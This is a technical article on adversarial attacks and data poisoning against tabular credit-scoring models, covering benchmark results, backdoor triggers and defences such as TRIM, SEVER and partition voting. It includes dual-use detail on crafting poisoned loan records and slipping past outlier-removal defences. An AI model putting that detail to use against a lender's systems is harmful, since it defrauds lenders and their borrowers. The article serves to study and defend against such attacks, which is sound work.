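Many tests of tabular models use attacks from image research. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such attacks on four kinds of model and eleven public datasets, none of them about lending. On census and criminal-justice records, the three attacks that cap the change to each feature, including PGD, turned nearly every record into a statistical outlier. This is probably partly because the cap was large, at 0.3 of each feature's range.

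Most of the attacks barely changed the categorical features. PGD changed them in ways that no person could imitate. The census data encodes eight categorical features as 99 yes/no columns, so switching all eight to new values would alter 16 columns, but PGD altered about half of the 99. A typical altered record would list several occupations at once, or fractions of them, and a lender's ordinary data checks would reject it.

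Counting these impossible records as successful attacks makes the model look weaker than it is, while discarding them can make it look stronger, because the attack has wasted effort on them. Simonetto and colleagues showed in 2023 how large the second error can be. A credit model called TabTransformer caught 70.6% of bad loans on unaltered data and 58.4% under a gradient attack with a penalty for breaking the rules. When the researchers added a stronger gradient attack and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines the most promising altered records and needs no gradient, the model caught only 13.5%.

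Whether altered records obey the rules seems to matter less in training than in testing. In the same study, TabTransformer caught 70.8% of bad loans under the full attack after training on records altered without regard to the rules, which are much easier to produce.

### Five neural networks on credit data

The broadest comparison so far is *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models on five tasks: credit scoring, phishing, malware, hostile network traffic and survival in intensive care. The attack again combines gradients with evolutionary search, and any altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

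The credit task uses 1.2 million Lending Club loans, about 20% of which went bad. The benchmark's "accuracy" covers only the loans that went bad, so the figures below are the percentages of bad loans each model catches.

| Model | Ordinary training, unaltered data | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, unaltered data | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
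| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TabTransformer and RLN had almost no resistance to attack after ordinary training, but caught most bad loans under attack after adversarial training. The table omits how often they wrongly flagged good borrowers, but this can be calculated from the benchmark's detailed results. TabTransformer's rate rose from about 38% after ordinary training to about 45% after adversarial training, while RLN's rose only from 37% to 39%. RLN may therefore be the better choice, even though it catches fewer bad loans under attack.

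VIME gained little from adversarial training. STG had been fairly robust without any defence, but adversarial training ruined it. TabNet stopped flagging any borrowers as likely to default, yet its overall accuracy rose from 65.6% to 79.9%, because about 80% of borrowers repay and it now approved everyone. A lender that watched only overall accuracy would have mistaken this for an improvement.

Some of TabNet's collapse comes from its cut-off between approval and refusal. AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TabNet's AUC fell from 0.722 to 0.656, so its scores still ranked borrowers better than guessing, and a different cut-off would let it detect some of the defaulters it missed.

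Performance on unaltered data did not indicate which models would resist attack. After ordinary training, all five had an AUC between 0.709 and 0.722, but under attack they caught between zero and 53.6% of bad loans. Results also varied by task. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 8.9% to 56.7%, whereas all the malware models resisted the attack without it. Adding artificial records to the training data often helped, but no method of generating them was best in every case.

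### The 2026 Lending Club study

In September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues published a study of whether training a credit model against one attack protects it from other attacks. Using data on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans, they trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), a neural network and a transformer.

The study used four attacks. One takes a single gradient step, and PGD takes forty smaller ones, both with an ε of 0.1. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Random corruption pushes some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, without using the model. The three gradient-based attacks could alter only income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of that credit in use. Random corruption could also alter the loan's purpose and the postcode. In adversarial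 training, one record in five was altered, and a mixed regime used all four attacks.

The next table gives the percentage of defaults that logistic regression caught. The one-step attack and PGD share a column because their results were identical, as expected for a model whose slope is the same everywhere.

| Trained on | Unaltered data | One-step attack or PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
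| Unaltered records only | 75.8 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| One-step attack | 71.0 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| PGD | 74.5 | 89.9 | 76.8 | 72.2 |
| DeepFool | 76.5 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Random corruption | 75.3 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 72.9 |
| Mixed | 74.6 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 72.2 |

Training on the one-step attack raised detection under that attack from 65.0% to 86.8%, but lowered it on unaltered data from 75.8% to 71.0%. The drop came mostly from the model becoming more lenient, which a lender could correct by moving the cut-off. The model also wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers (14.0% instead of 16.1%), and its AUC on unaltered data barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.898.

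Protection barely carried over between gradient attacks and random corruption. Models trained on the one-step attack or PGD caught slightly fewer defaults under random corruption than the undefended model did, and training on random corruption left detection under the gradient attacks at 65.0%. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend the mixed regime when a lender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. With logistic regression, the mixed regime lost only a point or two on unaltered and randomly corrupted data.

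### A result that looks too good

After training on the one-step attack, logistic regression and the transformer both performed better on attacked data than on unaltered data, although attacks are meant to make prediction harder. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.947 on attacked data and 0.898 on unaltered data, and the transformer had 0.980 and 0.901. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks shift the alterable features by a fixed amount, and that the trained model learns to recognise the shift.

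In their tables, each model correctly classified the same share of good borrowers under the gradient attacks as on unaltered data (86.0% for the logistic regression trained on the one-step attack). So the attacks seem to have altered only the defaulters, which fits the stated aim of making bad loans pass as good ones. If so, any trace of alteration identifies a defaulter, and the model can score well by detecting the alteration instead of judging the underlying risk.

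Another problem is that the altered test records for logistic regression were probably computed against a model other than the trained one, most likely the undefended version. An attacker who knows the weights of a linear model and wants a loan approved can only push the score towards approval, so the share of defaults caught should not rise. Here it rose from 71.0% to 86.8%. An adaptive attacker would compute the changes against the trained model. If that model had learned to treat a slightly inflated income as a sign of default, a dishonest applicant might do better by understating income.

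This is an inference from the published tables. An experiment that also altered the repayers' records and recomputed the attack for each trained model would test it. Altering the repayers' records matters in practice because people who will repay also round up their incomes, and a model that had learned to detect the rounding would reject them.

The result for the transformer trained on DeepFool is more believable. It caught 72.2% of defaults on unaltered data and about 71% under each gradient-based attack, while the undefended transformer caught between 50.5% and 65.6% under those attacks. A robust model should perform slightly worse under attack than on unaltered data, as this one did, but the doubt about how the researchers computed the attacks applies here too.

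The undefended models may also be more vulnerable than they appeared in this experiment. Their AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered data is far above the 0.72 or so in the 2024 benchmark on loans from the same platform. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain information that reveals the outcome. If this version does, and the attacks couldn't alter the column responsible, the models could have kept relying on it under attack. A repeat of the experiment on loans from another platform, Prosper, is consistent with this. There the undefended neural network's AUC fell from 0.698 on unaltered data to 0.588 under the one-step attack and 0.545 under DeepFool, which is close to guessing. On Lending Club it had fallen only from 0.901 to between 0.872 and 0.878 under the gradient-based attacks. The odd result also appeared on Prosper, where the neural network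 trained on the one-step attack had an AUC of 0.705 on unaltered data and 0.811 on attacked data.

### Boosted decision trees

Many firms score the records in their tables with boosted decision trees such as XGBoost and have little reason to switch to neural networks. In the 2024 benchmark, XGBoost's AUC on unaltered credit data was 0.723, level with the best neural network. Each tree uses the answers to a few yes/no questions about an applicant to assign a number. The model adds up these numbers, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

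PGD can't attack such a model directly. If a tree splits on whether debt exceeds 40% of income, an applicant at 41% gets the same score as one at 45%, so the gradient is zero. Yet the applicant at 41% could change the score by understating the ratio by two points. As with the rounding defence described earlier, the zero gradient doesn't make the model safer.

Kireev and colleagues used a search that needs only the model's score. It tries changing one feature at a time, keeps the change that brings the most progress per dollar, and repeats. On the card transactions, averaged over boosted trees, logistic regression and TabNet, it succeeded 45% of the time with a $10 budget and 57% with a $30 budget. The boosted trees were the most accurate of the three models, at 83%, but attackers who required a profit could still make up to about $200 per attack against them.

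The standard algorithm for training a decision tree tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from repayers. The robust version assumes that applicants near a threshold may cross it, and scores each threshold by how well it would separate the two groups in the worst case.

A lender might use ten past loans to set the debt ratio above which it refuses applicants, who can understate their ratio by up to 0.05. The five repayers have ratios of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.38, and the five defaulters have 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.40 separates the two groups perfectly, so ordinary training would select it, but three defaulters could get approved by understating their ratios. A threshold of 0.30 wrongly refuses the repayer at 0.38 but approves no defaulters, even if they all understate their ratios. Robust training would select 0.30 because it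 makes at most one error instead of three.

The calculation is easy because each split tests one feature, and only applicants close enough to the threshold to cross it matter. In an ensemble, every tree receives the same false application, so the worst case depends on their combined output. If every tree has just one split and each feature has a separate limit on how far it can be changed, the developer can work out the worst case for each feature and add up the results. With deeper trees, adding up each tree's worst case still gives a safe but overcautious bound, because there may be no single application that is the worst case for every tree.

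Kireev and colleagues point out that setting a separate limit on each feature ignores the total cost of an attack. A lender might accept that an applicant could fake a phone number, a car or a diploma, but doubt that many would pay to fake all three. Their own cost-aware training would account for the total, but it relies on gradients, so it doesn't work on trees.

Recent large tests provide little evidence of how well robust trees withstand attacks. The 2024 benchmark evaluates XGBoost only on unaltered data, and neither *TabAttackBench* nor the Lending Club study includes boosted trees. A lender that relies on boosted trees can't take a robustness figure from these studies, so it would have to attack its own model with a search that respects the feature rules and needs no gradient.

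## Why does robustness to altered inputs not protect against poisoned training data?

A lender that has trained its model to withstand dishonest applications has still fitted it to whatever data its brokers and partners sent. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, attribute this gap to when the data are altered. An applicant misstates a figure after the lender has fitted the model, so the lender should trust its records and prepare for new data that differ from them. But when a partner corrupts loan histories before the model is fitted, the records are misleading even if conditions haven't changed, so the lender should doubt them.

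### A worst case built around the wrong centre

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, is the general method for a world that may change after training. A distribution here is a statement of how common each kind of record is. The training table is itself a distribution, which gives each of its n rows a weight of 1/n. The developer picks a distance r, considers every distribution within r of the table, and looks for the model settings that minimise the worst average loss among them:

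DRO loss = the maximum of (average loss under Q) over all distributions Q within distance r of the training data

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Later researchers instead built the set of possible distributions around the observed data.

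DRO can measure distance in several ways. Some versions change only the weights of the records, which covers a future where one type of borrower becomes more common. Others use a Wasserstein distance, which lets the records themselves move and measures how far they go. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that if no record may move further than ε, the DRO loss equals the robust loss that adversarial training minimises. Adversarial training is therefore a form of DRO, and its worst case also lies near the training data, whether or not that data has been poisoned.

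Suppose the lender has 100 real loans to self-employed drivers, 20 of which defaulted, and a broker adds 100 invented loans, all marked as repaid. The default rate in the table falls to 10%. A lender that allows for an error of five percentage points prepares for at most 15%, while the true rate is 20%. Doubling the allowance would cover the true rate. But if a rival had added 100 invented defaults instead, the table would show 60%, and preparing for an even higher rate would take the lender further from the true 20%.

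Robust statistics, the older field that deals with corrupted data, minimises a model's best-case loss, whereas DRO minimises its worst-case loss. Blanchet and colleagues describe robust statistics as a search through the distributions that the data might have had before the corruption, for the one that a good model fits best. This optimism is reasonable because the attacker has already changed the data, and most of the table still describes real borrowers.

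### Ninety-five honest records and five poisoned ones

In this example, a model is partway through training on 100 loan records. The 95 genuine records each have a loss of 0.2, which means the model gave the actual outcome a probability of about 82%. The other five are fabricated and have false labels. Each has a loss of 4.0, because the model gave that label a probability of less than 2%. The next table gives the total loss under each of three objectives.

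| Objective | Loss from honest records | Loss from poisoned records | Poison's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 records | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Average of the worst ten | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Average after dropping the five highest losses | 19 | 0 | 0% |

Averaging the worst tenth is a form of DRO in which any record's weight may grow tenfold. The worst case puts all the weight on the ten records the model fits worst, five of which are poisoned. The next training step then mostly fits the model to the false labels. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call this kind of objective the opposite of robust estimation from contaminated data.

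Adversarial training can spread a false label over a wider range of inputs, even though it doesn't reweight the records. For example, a poisoned dataset might contain an invented borrower with a scaled debt of 0.5, a scaled income of 0.3 and the label "repaid". Ordinary training pushes the model to approve that one combination. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 varies each figure by up to 0.1 but keeps the label, so it pushes the model to approve everyone with a debt between 0.4 and 0.6 and an income between 0.2 and 0.4.

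Dropping the highest losses worked perfectly in the table because the poison was easy to spot. It would fail if five of the honest loans had gone to seasonal workers with unusual finances and a loss of 1.5 each, and a more careful attacker had invented five borrowers with a loss of only 1.0 each. Dropping the five highest losses would then remove the seasonal workers and keep all the poison, raising the poison's share of the objective from 16% to 22%. The lender also has to guess how many records to drop. Backdoor records can be even harder to catch this way, because a model that has learned the trigger fits them well and so gives them low losses.

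The seasonal workers are also a reason to keep using DRO. Blanchet and colleagues note that researchers use its reweighting forms to improve results for small groups that count for little in an ordinary average. But a high loss may come from a neglected customer or from a false record, and the lender can't tell which from the size of the loss.

*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists further problems with removing outliers before fitting the model. A detector tuned to one kind of outlier can miss others, and one that removes too many records leaves too little data. The paper instead proposes correcting suspicious records while fitting the model, with a penalty for each correction that grows more slowly than the distance the record is moved. If the penalty is the square root of the distance, moving one record by 100 units adds a penalty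 of 10, while moving 100 records by one unit each adds 100. The total penalty is therefore lowest when the method moves a few records a long way and leaves the rest unchanged. This suits gross errors, but the method is unlikely to move poisoned records that already look ordinary.

### Guarding against both at once

A lender that faces both false applications and false loan histories might try to cover them with one large set of possibilities. Li and colleagues show that one earlier proposal of this kind goes wrong. As the expected change after training shrinks to zero, the proposal should turn into an ordinary method for contaminated data, but they prove that it turns into a variant of the worst-tail average, the objective that gave the poisoned data a 95% share.

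Their own method keeps the two problems apart. An attacker inspects the honest records and replaces a fixed share of them with anything at all, false labels included. The aim is then to find a model that does well in the worst case near the honest distribution, which the lender never sees. The solution has two parts:

- For the losses they consider, the worst case equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. This removes the inner maximisation, much as the hand calculation did for the linear score 2a − b.
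- Training still needs averages over the honest records. The algorithm estimates these with a method from robust statistics that limits how far the corrupted records can pull an average.

The resulting model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most an amount of the order of the square root of the contamination rate. Cutting the rate to a quarter, for example from 4% to 1%, halves this bound, because the square root falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The bound also depends on the spread of the features, the size of the best model's weights and a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so neither figure is a loss that the lender could expect to see.

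The theorem requires a loss that depends on a linear score, is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points where training could get stuck) and grows no faster than in proportion to the score. Logistic regression qualifies, but neural networks and boosted trees don't. The honest features must have bounded variance, and the table must have enough rows for its number of features. The theorem also assumes that the change after training affects only features, not labels, and that its average size across all applicants is limited, so a few applicants' features may change a lot.

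Li and colleagues leave other kinds of DRO and nonconvex losses to future work, and the paper's main text has proofs but no experiments. The guarantee is also for average loss, so it could hold for a model that makes wrong predictions for most of a small group, such as the broker's drivers.

### When adversarial training makes a backdoor stronger

Adversarial training changes how a model responds to poisoned data, sometimes for the worse. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small patch on 5% of the training pictures, all from one class, and kept their correct labels. They then trained one network in the ordinary way and another with PGD, and counted how often the patch made each network assign a test picture to the attacker's class.

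| Dataset | Backdoor success after ordinary training | Backdoor success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, training a model to resist altered inputs raised the attack's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. In a test with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, a method that certifies robustness to altered inputs raised it from 81.8% to 100%. The certificate does not protect against poisoning because the certified prediction may be the one the attacker wanted.

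Weng and colleagues think this happens because an adversarially trained network ignores faint patterns, which tiny changes can erase, and relies more on features that survive those changes. A bright patch survives, and in the poisoned data it always appears with the same class. This explanation may be incomplete, because a subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a few pixels, also worked better after adversarial training (72.4% on CIFAR-10, up from 33.5%). NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, suggested in its published review that the paper claim only that robust models rely on different features, and so tend to pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class, rather than claim a general trade-off.

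### When it helps

Tao and colleagues studied an attacker who slightly alters the features of training records, leaves the labels correct, and wants the model to fail on everyone. Adversarial training provides a guarantee against this attack. Suppose a partner changes a borrower's debt ratio from 0.40 to 0.35. A lender that trains against changes of up to 0.05 considers every ratio from 0.30 to 0.40, which includes the true one. The loss on the true record can't exceed the worst loss in that range, so reducing the worst loss also limits the loss on the true record. If the lender trained only against changes of up to 0.03, the range would stop at 0.38 and the guarantee would fail. It also fails for an invented borrower, who has no true record for the range to include.

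In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues used six such attacks, altering each colour value by up to 8 levels. An ordinarily trained network scored 94.6% on unaltered test pictures when its training data was clean, but only between 9.4% and 61.4% when it was poisoned. Guessing would score 10%. With adversarial training, the network scored 85.2% when the training data was clean and between 82.8% and 86.7% when it was poisoned. Adding random noise during training hardly helped.

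The defender has to choose ε without knowing how much the attacker changed, but in practice the choice did not have to be exact. Against attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5, the best ε was between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack, and a larger ε reduced accuracy slightly.

### Why the type of trigger matters

The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks differ. Adversarial training covers small changes to correctly labelled records, but not a bright patch. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by varying both the trigger and the changes used in training. One kind of adversarial training altered colour values, as PGD usually does, and another, called spatial training, moved pixels. The figures below are backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10.

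| Training method | Small patch as trigger | Faint pattern over the whole picture as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 98% |
| Against colour changes | 100% at 12 levels, near 0% at 16 | 5% at 4 levels |
| Against shifted pixels | 3% | about 80% |
| Against both | 3% | 4% |

Colour changes can drown out a faint pattern, but they can drown out a strong patch only if the limit is so large that the network's accuracy falls to about 70%. Shifting pixels breaks up the patch but leaves much of the faint pattern intact. Gao and colleagues also found that, with the patch, backdoor success rose as the limit on colour changes grew to 12 levels, which confirmed Weng and colleagues' finding over that range. Success fell only at higher limits.

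Across seven backdoor attacks, training against both kinds of change cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on adversarial training, but it failed. They suspect that their method couldn't solve the attack's difficult optimisation problem, so a better search might succeed.

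### Training against poison itself

Another option is to simulate poisoning, rather than evasion, during training. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) randomly split each batch of training records into two groups, one standing in for poison and the other for the cases an attacker might target. A short simulated attack alters the first group to mislead the model about the second. The model then trains on both groups with their original labels, which makes it less sensitive to that kind of manipulation. The simulation needs only a few steps because it works on the current model, whereas a real attacker has to prepare poison with a substitute model.

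Geiping and colleagues report that the method withstands adaptive attacks and reduces accuracy less than adversarial training against evasion does. But the developer must choose a limit on how far poison can alter a record, so the defence does not cover a partner who invents whole borrowers. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such training as most suitable when the defender can anticipate how the poisoning works. It adds that the gains can be uneven when poisoned and honest records are mixed, and that the computation is more practical for smaller models than for repeated training of the largest ones.

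A 2026 analysis suggests that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable with a closely related defence. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, penalises the model for having a loss that changes quickly when its input changes, which is roughly what adversarial training does for small ε. He proves that the penalty weakens backdoors and also reduces the model's ability to fit its data. In his simplest case, m nearly identical poisoned records move the prediction on a triggered input towards the false label by a fraction

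m / (m + c)

where c grows with the strength of the model's penalties. If the lender's table contains 1,000 such records and c is 1,000, the prediction moves halfway. Raising c to 4,000 reduces the movement to a fifth. The formula doesn't depend on the records being false, so 1,000 honest loans of an equally distinctive kind would lose influence in the same way. For linear models, Granziol shows that the penalty is just a stronger form of ridge regularisation, a standard method of keeping weights small. A lender that uses logistic regression may therefore already have a mild version of this defence.

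All these experiments used pictures, and a loan table could behave differently. In the Lending Club study, the gradient-based attacks used for adversarial training altered only income and three debt figures. If a backdoor's trigger were an unusual loan amount combined with a rare purpose, that training would never alter it. The training might even strengthen the trigger by making the model rely less on the figures that applicants can misstate and more on the columns that stayed fixed. A lender could check by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of its own table, training one model with adversarial training and one without, and comparing how often the trigger works.

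## Can a model be trained safely when some of its data is malicious?

A lender that can't find every false loan history by hand can still choose a training method that limits the harm those records do. Some methods fit a model, then remove records that seem to be distorting it. Others train many models on different samples of the data, let them vote on each decision, and prove that a stated number of bad records can't change a particular result. Methods that remove suspicious records have withstood far more malicious data in experiments, but voting methods offer firmer guarantees.

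### Refitting without the worst-fitting records

If the lender fits a model once and drops the records with the highest losses, it relies on losses from a model that the poison has already distorted. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a method called TRIM that repeats the process until it settles. They designed it for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as an interest rate, as a weighted sum of the features. If a table has 1,000 records and the lender believes that 100 of them are poisoned, TRIM works as follows:

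1. Pick 900 records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use this model to predict the value for all 1,000 records, and measure each error.
3. Keep the 900 records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

A record that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. The procedure always stops, because choosing the 900 best-fitting records and refitting the model never raise the loss, and the number of possible sets of 900 is finite. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

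TRIM's error guarantee holds however the attacker produced the poisoned records, but only if TRIM finds the best possible set of records to keep, which it may not do. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of honest ones. Under the guarantee, TRIM's mean squared error on at least a fraction 1 − α of the honest records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss that training on honest data alone would have achieved. For α = 0.2, this factor is 1.25.

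The guarantee also excludes one honest record for every poisoned one. If a broker supplies 2,000 invented loans, the model could misjudge all 500 or so self-employed drivers in the lender's table and still meet the guarantee.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on datasets of house prices, Lending Club interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They used 1,400 records from each dataset and poisoned between 4% and 20%. On house prices, the attack raised the mean squared error of ridge regression to 60 times its normal level. On the warfarin data, with 20% poisoned, the median change in a patient's recommended dose was 139% or more. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of its level without poison on all three datasets. Older statistical methods for handling outliers did much worse, because the poisoned records looked like ordinary ones. With one of these methods, Huber regression,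 the error was about three times as high as with no defence.

The loan results are a weaker test than the others because interest rates don't follow a straight line closely even in honest data, and the attacks did less damage there to begin with. All the tests used attacks meant to make predictions worse in general, so they don't show whether TRIM stops an attack on a chosen group.

The biggest practical difficulty with TRIM is that it requires the number of poisoned records, which the researchers supplied in these experiments. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that underestimating this number left some poisoned records in the data, while overestimating it made TRIM discard clean records. Both mistakes increased the error on test data.

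### Records that push in the same direction

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) assesses records by their gradients instead of their losses. A record's gradient shows how it pushes each of the model's settings during training. When ordinary training finishes, the pushes from all the records cancel out, because otherwise a further adjustment would reduce the average loss. If poison has moved the model, the poisoned records must therefore be pushing against the honest ones. Suppose 5% of records are poisoned and each pushes in the same direction with a strength of 5. The other 95% can balance them with an average push of only 0.26.

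Malicious records can be hard to spot by the overall size of their gradients. In a model with 500 parameters, if honest gradients vary by about 1 in each, a typical honest gradient has a length of √500, or about 22.4. Adding a push of 5 in one direction raises the length only to 22.9. The push stands out when gradients are measured along that direction, because nearly all the honest records lie within about 2 of zero there.

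SEVER looks for this direction:

1. Train the model in the usual way.
2. Compute each record's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its position along that direction, and remove the records with the highest scores.
5. Retrain on the rest and repeat.

The method assumes that gradients from clean data have limited variance in every direction. If they do, the bound on the remaining error grows with the square root of the contamination rate and doesn't depend on the number of features. This matters for tables with many features, because simple outlier removal tolerates less poisoned data as features are added.

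Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on 4,137 emails from the company Enron, using 5,116 features to classify them as spam or not. Without poison, the error was 3%. They then poisoned 1% of the data in 96 ways. SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, while the worst errors for the alternatives ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poisoned, SEVER's error reached 13.5%, because two rounds of removal weren't enough against six of the attacks. The model had at first classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and SEVER didn't detect them until it had removed others. A third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less for all six.

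Like trimming, SEVER might remove honest borrowers with unusual finances, such as seasonal workers, because they too would push the model in a shared direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often varies strongly in a few directions, which their method doesn't yet take into account. A lender should therefore check whose records SEVER removes. SEVER can also miss a backdoor, as trimming can, because records that the model fits well have small gradients as well as low losses.

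### Splitting the data and taking a vote

With the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the lender splits its table into 100 parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every application. The lender does not have to decide which records are suspicious.

Suppose that 70 models vote to refuse an applicant and 30 vote to approve. An added record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches from refusal to approval narrows the gap of 40 by two, so an attacker needs to add 20 records, each in a different part, to produce a tie. The refusal still stands after 20 added records if ties count as refusals, and after 19 if they count as approvals. Deleting a record can also change at most one vote. Editing a record can change two, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may land in another,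 so the refusal stands after only about 10 edits.

The proof requires that a record's part depend only on its own contents. The lender can assign records with a hash function, which converts a record's contents into a number by a fixed rule. If it assigned records to parts in turn instead, one extra record at the top could move every other record to a different part. Training must also produce the same model every time it is run on the same records.

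The lender has only the table that may already contain poison, but the guarantee holds whether it is calculated from the clean table or the poisoned one. If 20 changes to this table couldn't alter the result of the vote, and no more than 20 of its rows are false additions, then training on the honest rows alone would have led to the same decision, though that decision could still be wrong. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't cause errors in models trained on honest data.

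Twenty records are 0.02% of a table of 100,000. Even a unanimous vote withstands only about 50 malicious records, or 0.05%. To withstand 2,000 fake loans from one broker, the winning side would need to lead by about 4,000 votes. The lender would have to split its table into at least 4,000 parts of 25 loans each, and nearly all the models would have to agree.

Models trained on smaller parts are also less accurate, as Levine and Feizi found with images. The last column of the following table gives the number of additions or deletions at which the method is still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

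| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Clean accuracy | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | About 780 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | About 390 | 55.90% | 4 |

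Ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 reach about 95% accuracy, so splitting the data into 50 parts seems to lower accuracy by around 25 percentage points, although the networks aren't the same. Using more parts can even weaken the guarantee, because poorly trained models disagree more often, which makes the votes closer. Accuracy would probably fall less for a lender, since a logistic regression with a few dozen columns can learn a good deal from 1,000 loans. The method also works with boosted trees or any other model whose training is repeatable.

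If the attacker can change only labels, Levine and Feizi's method can do much better. Each model learns from the features of every record but uses only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, clean accuracy was 89.02%, and half of the test images were still classified correctly with 392 changed labels. This version would suit a lender worried about an intruder who swaps "repaid" and "defaulted" labels, but it gives no protection against a broker who invents borrowers.

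*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes n honest records, a table of N records can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. So if the lender needs 1,000 loans to train a good model, its table of 100,000 could tolerate some modest multiple of 100 false ones. If the conjecture is correct, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

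The same proof could cover more malicious records if a lender assigned records to parts by supplier. If all of a broker's records went into one part, the broker could change only one vote, however many loans it invented. But a model trained on one broker's clients may judge other applicants badly. The lender would also have to be sure who sent each record, because a broker that could pose as 20 suppliers might control 20 votes.

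### Random samples with added noise

Partition voting treats a record that an attacker has changed slightly the same as one that is wholly invented. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) gives stronger guarantees when the changes are small. Its framework separately specifies how many training records the attacker can alter, how far each record's features can move, whether labels can change, and how far the attacker can alter the new input. It can therefore describe both parts of a backdoor attack, the poisoned training data and the altered input.

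The method extends randomised smoothing from the new input to the training data as well. For each vote, the developer draws a small random sample of the training records, adds noise to their features and sometimes their labels, trains a model on this noisy sample, and uses the model to classify a noisy copy of the new input.

A simplified calculation shows why the combination helps. Suppose an attacker has altered 200 of the lender's 100,000 rows, and each model trains on 100 rows drawn at random. About 82% of the samples contain no altered row. If a single altered row could control a model, the attacker could change up to 18% of the votes. Now suppose no alteration moves a row further than σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The noisy versions of the original and altered rows then overlap so much that one altered row can change a model's vote at most 38% of the time, and the attacker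 can change only about 7% of all votes. A 60–40 decision would survive the loss of 7 percentage points but not 18.

Rose and Oprea measure this overlap with f-divergences, a family of formulas for how much two probability distributions differ. With f-divergences, they can combine different types of noise and different limits on the attacker without a new proof for each combination.

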